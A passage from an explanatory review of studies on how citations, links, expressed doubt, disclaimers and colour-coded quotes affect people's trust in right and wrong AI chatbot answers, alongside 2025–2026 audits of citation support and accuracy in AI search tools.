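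The notice could also mislead people. For example, one chatbot might correctly answer the pulley question with 1.96 from memory, while another cites a textbook page but wrongly gives 3.27. Łajewska and Balog don't report how many of their answers were false, so their study shows that people moved towards better-sourced answers, which may not always have been more accurate.

Even with the explanations, people did not favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or easier to act on, and one praised its "practical, named resources". Others relied on what they already knew about the subject.

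### Accurate links beside wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test because the researchers knew which answers were true. They gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but were told not to run their own searches.

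| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This reflects the use of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

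Links did reduce reliance on wrong answers, by 10 points. A rough 95% confidence interval is

10.0 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 3 to 17 points.

The 6-point rise for right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the effect of links differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). This is good evidence that links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

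Whether a chatbot should give links alone or add an explanation depends on how often it is right. When Theta was right, 79.9% of people gave the correct answer with both features and 73.4% with links alone. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.1% and 31.8%. If a is the share of questions that the chatbot gets right, people end up with more correct answers from both features when

79.9a + 23.1(1 − a) > 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a),

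which means when a is above about 57%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would be correct about 74% of the time with both features and 69% with links alone. They would still catch fewer of its errors with both. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot as they treated Theta.

Links raised participants' rating of how well Theta justified its wrong answers from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though fewer people adopted those answers. The rating for right answers rose more, from 2.58 to 4.45. A researcher who looked only at the ratings of wrong answers would have concluded that the links misled people.

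### Why good links helped when people overlook bad ones

Kim and colleagues varied the quality of the answers, while Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral varied the quality of the links and found that bad citations reduced trust little or not at all. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Theta's links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a linked page could contradict a wrong answer, which an irrelevant page could not do. In free-text comments, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources.

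Most people didn't click in this experiment either. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% of those who had no links. People opened a source for a quarter of the wrong answers that had links, so clicking accounts for roughly

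0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5) ≈ 4.4 points

of an overall gain of about 8. This is only a rough estimate, because people who click may be more careful in general. The small gain among people who didn't click could be due to chance.

Opening a source was far from a guarantee. Even then, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

Some wrong answers contradicted themselves in text that people could read without clicking. For example, one of Theta's answers put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the gap may partly reflect those particular questions. The gap fits Li and Aral's finding that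 people respond to orange highlighting within an answer.

### When a passage seems to support a wrong answer

Reading the source may not help if it appears to agree with a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with the passages it cited. They had to mark whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

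Apparent support was a useful clue. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought that at least one passage supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But it also went with more mistakes when the AI was wrong:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
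| Physician right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians followed good advice 43 percentage points more often when a passage seemed to support it, and bad advice 57 points more often. They were therefore worse at telling good advice from bad when they saw apparent support, following good advice only 12 points more often than bad, compared with 26 points when they saw none.

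The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supporting and unsupporting passages. A physician who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read its passages more generously, in which case the passages weren't what persuaded them.

Still, in the pulley example, a student who didn't put the numbers into the textbook's formula could wrongly take it as support for 3.27.

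### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot can also word its answer cautiously, which may prompt people to check it. In an early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 people eight medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers with links that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in July 2023, and half of the answers were wrong. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

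Having the AI express doubt in the first person lowered people's agreement with it from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not significant. People without AI did about as well as the first-person group, with 74.2% correct, but the AI in this comparison was unusually unreliable, giving wrong answers half the time.

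An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first-person group, when the AI was wrong, people were correct 52.0% of the time if it expressed doubt and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal doubt lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, from 94.8% to 83.1%, but raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong.

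The researchers added the phrases at random, so "I'm not sure" did not indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. Phrases that matched the chatbot's real uncertainty might help more. First-person doubt also had a drawback for the developer: it lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

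In the 2025 workshop paper *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park showed six participants answers with or without the phrase "I'm not sure" and with citations that either supported the answer or were unrelated to it. Participants opened the source in 70% of trials with the phrase and 30% of trials without it. After opening it, they adopted 58% of answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

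These figures are hard to reconcile with the pilot's overall results. People adopted the answer in 66 (55%) of the 120 trials with an unrelated citation. In the 64 trials where they opened the source, they adopted only about 10 answers, so they must have adopted all 56 answers whose source they didn't open. For matching citations, the same calculation gives an adoption rate of only about 62% when the source wasn't opened, although people couldn't tell the two kinds of citation apart without opening them.

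Sohn and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, but they report how often people adopted answers only by whether the citation matched, not by whether the answer was correct. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers. The rise in checking is more promising, but the pilot had only six people, so this result needs to be tested in a larger study.

### Colour-coded quotes

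Software can also check the quotes in an answer and show the result in colour. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 creative professionals, who developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 documents. The software underlined quotes in green if they closely matched the source, yellow if they partially matched and red if the match was weak. Clicking a quote opened the source at the relevant passage. In the comparison version, quotes were plain text with numbered citations.

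Trust averaged 5.11 out of 7 with the colours and 4.58 without them (p = 0.036). The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotes yellow or red. The researchers reviewed those 84 and found that 79 were wrong: 37 were invented, 36 were attributed to the wrong source and 6 were paraphrased. They report no similar review of the green quotes, so it isn't clear how many errors the software missed.

The colours seem to have drawn attention to the quotes that most needed checking. Among people who hovered over both kinds, low-confidence quotes received about 3.2 hovers each and high-confidence quotes about 0.9. Xu and colleagues report a sixfold rise in hovering overall, but the underlined quotes gave people more to hover over, and they accounted for 525 of the 555 hovers in the colour version. Hovers on the numbered citations fell from about 90 to 30. People opened slightly more sources, an average of 2.6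 rather than 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study didn't measure whether people noticed the bad quotes. The colours and the clickable quotes were also tested together, so either could have raised trust. A green underline means only that the words closely match the document, not that they are true or support the sentence around them. One participant found some answers about hydrogen misleading and incorrect, while another said a 100% score increased their trust.

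### Disclaimers

The simplest warning is a fixed reminder to check the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a reminder with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, others saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and others saw the reasoning without the final answer. A control group saw the plain advice.

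The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. If people follow good advice 60% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. A warning that halved both rates would make people more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad, so the ratio would stay at 1.5.

The reminder raised this ratio significantly on the logic questions but not on the bean estimates. The other two displays helped people reject bad advice on the logic questions, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often, and the ratio didn't improve significantly. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures generally reduce overreliance without improving people's judgement of when to rely on the AI. The reminder's improvement came from only two logic questions. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message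 that never changes.

*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, found that a disclaimer about a chatbot's data sources had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. In the experiment, 508 people in Germany saw a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that its data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. Across both groups, 55% of participants failed a check on what they had read about the data sources, but excluding them didn't change the result. All of the chatbot's information was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the disclaimer helps people tell better answers from worse ones.

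The same fixed disclaimer appears beside both answers, 1.96 and 3.27, so the student can't use it to decide which one to doubt. It can help only if it prompts her to check them.

### Choosing a display for factual and subjective questions

For factual questions, the best-supported choice is a link to an accurate page, ideally one that opens at the passage containing the deciding fact. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and found that designers often leave references as "static decorations" rather than making them interactive tools for checking.

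Designers can also show problems where people will see them without clicking, for example by marking a quote that doesn't match its source or a figure that contradicts another in the same answer. If the software retrieved nothing, designers can say so in a notice, but the notice shouldn't imply that the answer is false. Before releasing any of these features, designers should test them on both right and wrong answers, including wrong ones whose citations look convincing.

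There is much less evidence on subjective questions. Some of Łajewska and Balog's participants dismissed citations for these, with one writing that "sources are not needed for subjective questions". An answer about the best Marvel film isn't true or false, so there may be nothing for a citation to prove. A note on what the answer leaves out may be more useful, particularly on a controversial subject. But the note should stay close to the question, because participants found extra breadth distracting when it didn't help answer it.

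Many subjective questions also have factual parts. Someone who asks which laptop to buy wants an opinion, but links for the price and battery life would let her check the facts the recommendation depends on.

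## How accurate and well supported are AI answers now?

Whether extra trust does good or harm depends partly on how often the answers deserve it. In audits from 2026, the best AI systems answered about nine in ten factual questions correctly. Citation support was much less consistent. The cited pages backed about 40% to 90% of what the systems wrote, depending on the system, the questions and the scoring rules.

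### How researchers measure citation support

An auditor splits an answer into claims, each stating one fact, and pairs each claim with its citations. A person or a language model then reads the cited page and judges whether it supports the claim. This produces two measures:

share of claims supported = claims that their citations support / all claims

share of citations that support their claim = supporting citations / all citations

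Researchers often call the first citation recall and the second citation precision. Suppose the chatbot gives the physics student a longer answer with five claims and four citations:

| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The 3 kg weight moves down and the 2 kg weight moves up. | Textbook page on pulleys | Yes | Yes |
| 2. They accelerate at 1.96 metres per second squared. | Textbook page on pulleys, textbook page on lenses | The first does, the second doesn't | Yes |
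| 3. The tension in the string is 23.5 newtons. | None | No | Yes |
| 4. This arrangement is an Atwood machine. | None | No | Yes |
| 5. George Atwood invented it in 1794. | A history website | Yes | No, it was 1784 |

Three of the five claims (60%) have support, three of the four citations (75%) support their claim, and four of the five claims (80%) are true. A chatbot could do well on one of the first two measures and badly on the other. If it cited only the pulley page, and only for the first claim, 100% of its citations would support their claims, but only 20% of its claims would have support.

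The result also depends on which page the auditor checks a claim against. Suppose the pulley page gives the formula for tension and the name "Atwood machine". An auditor who lets any cited page support any claim would count all five claims as supported. Another auditor might apply each citation to the uncited sentences before it, and so check claims 3 and 4 against the history website, which gives the name but not the tension. That auditor would find support for four of six pairs of claim and citation, or 67%.

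### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Oumi's audit, the one behind the New York Times article, checked whether Google's AI overviews were correct and whether their cited sources supported them. The company searched Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions written by OpenAI. It ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, when Gemini 3 did. Webb reports that about 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews answered the question correctly, while the cited sources supported 67% of the claims. Only 39% of the overviews were correct and had support for every claim.

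In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found much better support. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews, and split them into about 98,000 claims. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it.

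Much of the gap between 67% and 89% may come from the methods. Oumi's judge, a language model, read only the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues' judge read the full pages. The topics also differed. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, while about half of the trending searches were about sports, which many websites cover in detail.

The true share of unsupported claims in the trending searches may be below 11%. Xu and colleagues didn't download pages from social media or YouTube. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because the temperatures on a cited page had often changed by the time the software downloaded it.

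Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their credibility ratings of the cited websites and how well the overviews reflected those websites (r = 0.045). They didn't check whether the claims were true.

### Chatbots and research agents

Several chatbots now answer questions about recent news very accurately, at least when they can choose from a list of answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News stories in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

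Each question had five answer options. When the researchers repeated the test without the options on one day in April, the best systems scored 11 to 13% lower. BBC stories are also easy to find online, so the chatbots would probably do worse on news from smaller outlets.

Seo and colleagues conducted the largest audit of citation support on everyday questions. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, to ten models with web search. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% did not reflect their source faithfully. Most citations had either full support or none. The researchers also judged 27.1% of the sources unsuitable for the subject, and no model did well on both measures. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%. The figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%.

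Support can be weaker still in the long reports that AI research agents write after many searches. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the linked page supported the claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 94% were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim.

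Onweller and colleagues call this last measure "factual accuracy", but it compares the claim with the cited page rather than with the truth.

They also found that support fell as the agents searched more. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, but their scoring may also have contributed, because it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Agents that gathered more material might write more sentences per citation, and more of those sentences would then be scored as unsupported.

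Scores were much higher on DeepResearch Bench, an earlier test of research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that they ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the lower scores they found are probably due in part to their stricter rules.

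| Audit | Systems | Questions | Right answers | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Google AI Overviews with Gemini 3, February 2026 | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 91% | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | – | 89% of claims |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Six chatbots, February 2026 | Same-day BBC News | 69–96% | – |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models with web search, published May 2026 | Stack Exchange questions | – | 69% of citations |
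| Onweller and colleagues | 11 models from three large developers, published May 2026 | Research reports | – | 39–77% of claim-citation pairs |

Only Oumi's audit gives both numbers for the same answers.

### Why accuracy can rise while support falls

Between Oumi's two rounds, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct overviews that their sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from

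0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54% to 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%.

This can happen partly because Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on every claim, so extra detail can lower support without affecting accuracy. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims would be fully supported 77% of the time. An answer with 13 claims, about the average in the study by Xu and colleagues, would be fully supported 51% of the time.

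A model can also answer from memory and then cite a page that only seems to support the answer. A newer model that remembers more facts would be right more often, even if it were no better at citing sources.

This should matter less for news, because a model's training data can't include events that happened after its training. Suzgun and colleagues found that turning off web search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46%, and that more than 70% of errors came from retrieving the wrong source or missing the relevant content. When the chatbots found a correct source, they usually gave the right answer.

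Oumi's way of measuring support might also explain part of the fall. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may use parts of a page outside the linked fragment. If Gemini 3 did this more often than Gemini 2, Oumi's judge would have marked more claims as unsupported even if the full pages supported them just as often.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a version Google corrected. This addresses the errors, but not the objection that the questions differ from real searches.

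### What has changed since 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked human judges to check the citations of four early AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to be less well supported. Liu and colleagues suggested that some engines copied closely from web pages, so their citations were accurate but their answers didn't always address the question.

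The 89% that Xu and colleagues measured may overstate the improvement from 51.5%, because their more lenient rule let any page cited in an overview support any claim in it. The research agents' 39–77% is mostly below the 74.5% from 2023, but those agents had a harder task and were judged by a stricter rule. Support has probably improved for simple searches, but the audits don't show a clear improvement for long reports.

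The audits from 2025 mostly tested models that developers have since replaced. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

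A year later, Grok 4 got 95% of the BBC questions right. The earlier 6% score was for tracing excerpts to their articles, which is a different task from answering questions about the news, so the two scores can't be compared to measure progress. There is better evidence of progress on broken links. In the Tow Center's test, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, about 94% of the links from two newer Gemini models worked.

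A study published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, which can still be true, so it isn't the share of answers that were false.

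The main 2025 audit of AI answers to medical questions is SourceCheckup, by a team led from Stanford University. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports that 50 to 90% of the models' responses lacked full support from their sources. Xu and colleagues quote the same range as a share of individual statements, which would be far worse, since one unsupported statement makes a whole response fail. Suzgun and colleagues put the share of unsupported statements at 30 to 50%.

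AI Overviews did much better on health in the spring of 2026, when cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims. But that figure comes from only about 74 overviews on trending health searches, which may have been easier than SourceCheckup's questions.

### Hard and disputed questions

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI systems are more reliable on subjects where experts agree and good sources are plentiful, and notes that they often answer even where the science is unsettled. One passage is usually enough to answer a simple factual question, but sources on a disputed question may conflict, and a correct answer may need conditions that a short summary leaves out.

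The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some were simple, and others covered contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the main falsehoods about the contested subjects. But several chatbots presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole country, and some presented outdated information as current.

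Accuracy also varies by product. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, published a test based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

Chatbots are also less accurate when the question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed some of their news questions to include a false detail. Models that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19 to 70% on these, and the worst model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A user who misremembers a story could easily ask such a question.

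Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 93.7% of the claims in Google's AI overviews about politics, more than the average for all subjects. Google showed overviews for only 7.5% of the political searches, so it may have avoided the hardest ones. A fully supported answer can also be one-sided if the pages it cites are.

### Where automated judges go wrong

All of the 2026 audits of citation support used language models as judges, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of pages. These judges can make the same mistake as the systems they check and accept a page just because it is on the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well models spot bad legal citations. The models caught nearly all of the easy ones. The hardest ones cited the right court case but the wrong passage, and on one set of cases the models caught only 36.5 to 60.6% of them.

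Stricter judges also rejected more good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of the good ones in that set, fewer than any other model, but it also caught the fewest of the hardest bad ones, at 36.5%. If 30% of a chatbot's citations were bad in this subtle way, such a judge would flag

0.30 × 0.365 + 0.70 × 0.041 ≈ 14%

of all citations, so the chatbot would look about twice as reliable as it was. Real audits include many obvious failures as well, so they probably miss a smaller share.

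Researchers check their automated judges against people, but usually on small samples. Xu and colleagues had people review 100 verdicts, 40 of which had marked a claim as supported. The reviewers found that 2 of those 40 overstated the support. If 5% of all claims marked as supported lacked support, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%. But the two errors may have been milder, such as calling support clear when it was only vague. Oumi's published example of its check covers only 25 accurate overviews, and its judge made few mistakes on them.

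Even a perfect judge of whether citations support claims would measure only part of the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to its citation, to the cited passage, and to the reliability of the source.

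## How closely does trust follow accuracy?

People trust right AI answers more than wrong ones, but in most direct tests the difference is small. They tell the two apart better when they already know something about the subject or soon find out whether earlier answers were right, but they often use chatbots when neither is true.

### Calibration and discrimination in one example

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and its users accept 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. They accept 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and reject the other 5 wrong ones. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as good decisions, they make 65.

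The designers then add a cue, such as a citation. It might make users accept 90% of all answers, right or wrong, or it might help them tell the two apart, so that they accept 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones.

| Display | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| Cue that raises all acceptance | 72 | 18 | 74 |
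| Cue that helps users discriminate | 72 | 6 | 86 |

The cue that raises all acceptance improves decisions even though users are no better at spotting errors. They accept 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, so the cue stops paying once accepting a wrong answer costs more than four times as much as rejecting a right one. If a is the share of answers that are right, a cue that raises acceptance equally for all answers is worth having only when

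cost of accepting a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a right one < a / (1 − a).

For a chatbot that is right half the time, the limit is 1 instead of 4.

Calibration is different from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 80 of the 100 answers are right, a user who gives each one an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 20 to reject. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the opposite example of a person who discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, with 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% confidence in every wrong one.

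To measure calibration, researchers group answers by how confident people were, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. A user who was 95% confident in all 100 answers would have a calibration error of 15 percentage points. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the first two rows of the table have an AUC of 0.5 and the last has

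(1 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.8.

### What people infer from an explanation

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, and researchers can use these to measure the model's confidence in its answer. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well users can judge that confidence from the text.

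In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates separated them less well, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60.

People also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues wanted answers at every level of model confidence, so they included many questions that the models found hard. The models were right only 50 to 63% of the time, so a participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. It is harder to explain in this way why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a mixture of both gives them more chances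 to do so.

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The shortest explanations contained only that phrase and the answer, about 9 words, while the longest type had a median of up to 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest).

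The wording helped when it matched the model's internal probability. To simulate a chatbot that says "I am not sure" only when its confidence is low, the researchers kept only the ratings where phrase and probability agreed. In these ratings, calibration and discrimination were better than with the models' ordinary explanations.

Participants' improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't lead to better answers, though. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. The table above counts rejecting a wrong answer as a good decision, but a physics student who rejects 3.27 still has to find 1.96. Unlike the statement "I am not sure", a textbook page can help her find it.

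Matching the wording to the model's confidence also works only if that confidence follows accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten models to estimate whether they would get a question right. On questions similar to the training set, the estimates followed accuracy. On other subjects, they followed how often the model would give the same answer, so a model that always makes the same mistake could sound sure of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models are mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence.

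### Arguments for and against the answer

A chatbot could give reasons to doubt its answer instead of stating its confidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

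About 25 people saw each of five displays. One showed only the answer. The others added an argument that the answer was right, arguments for and against it, the model's full written reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning. The last column below applies the results to the worked example, in which 80 of 100 answers are right.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Good decisions per 100 if 80 are right |
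|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 57 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 68 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 65 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 69 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 63 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the full reasoning made people accept answers regardless of whether they were right. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones as people who saw only the answer, so they told right from wrong as well as people who saw both sides. The two-sided arguments stand out because people who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters most when mistakes have serious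 consequences.

Even that result is uncertain. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers per display, the 95% confidence interval for the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about

7.3 ± 1.96 × 7.2, or −7 to +21 points.

How helpful people found a display was a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other display. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The reasoning they found unhelpful may simply have been worse, since it mostly came with wrong answers.

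### When AI search gets a fact wrong

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, studied what people do when they can ask more than once. They had 90 people choose delivery vehicles for an imaginary business by finding which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a traditional search engine, and others used an AI tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in plain text without links.

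On the first four pairs, people did about equally well with either tool: 95% of answers were correct with AI and 92% with search. AI users were much faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per task across the experiment, while search users took 3.4. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the AI tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search users.

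The 51 AI users did not distinguish accurate information from wrong information on this task. All 24 who got accurate information chose correctly, and all 27 who got wrong information chose wrongly. Nobody who got a wrong response asked again about the same vehicle or measurement. Accuracy depended on how people asked. Those who pasted in the whole question mostly got a wrong answer, while the 11 who asked at least four separate questions all got accurate ones.

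Afterwards, both groups rated their tool about equally reliable. The AI users' ratings may have been a fair summary of their five tasks, since four had gone well. But an overall rating doesn't show whether a person noticed the one bad answer.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the software marked a measurement in red if the model (this time GPT-3) had given it a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green marks on more probable measurements, and a third saw plain text. On the task where the model tended to make mistakes, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

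The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 who saw coloured answers followed up on the difficult task, compared with 5 of 24 on an easier one. Of those who saw plain text, 2 of 19 followed up on each task.

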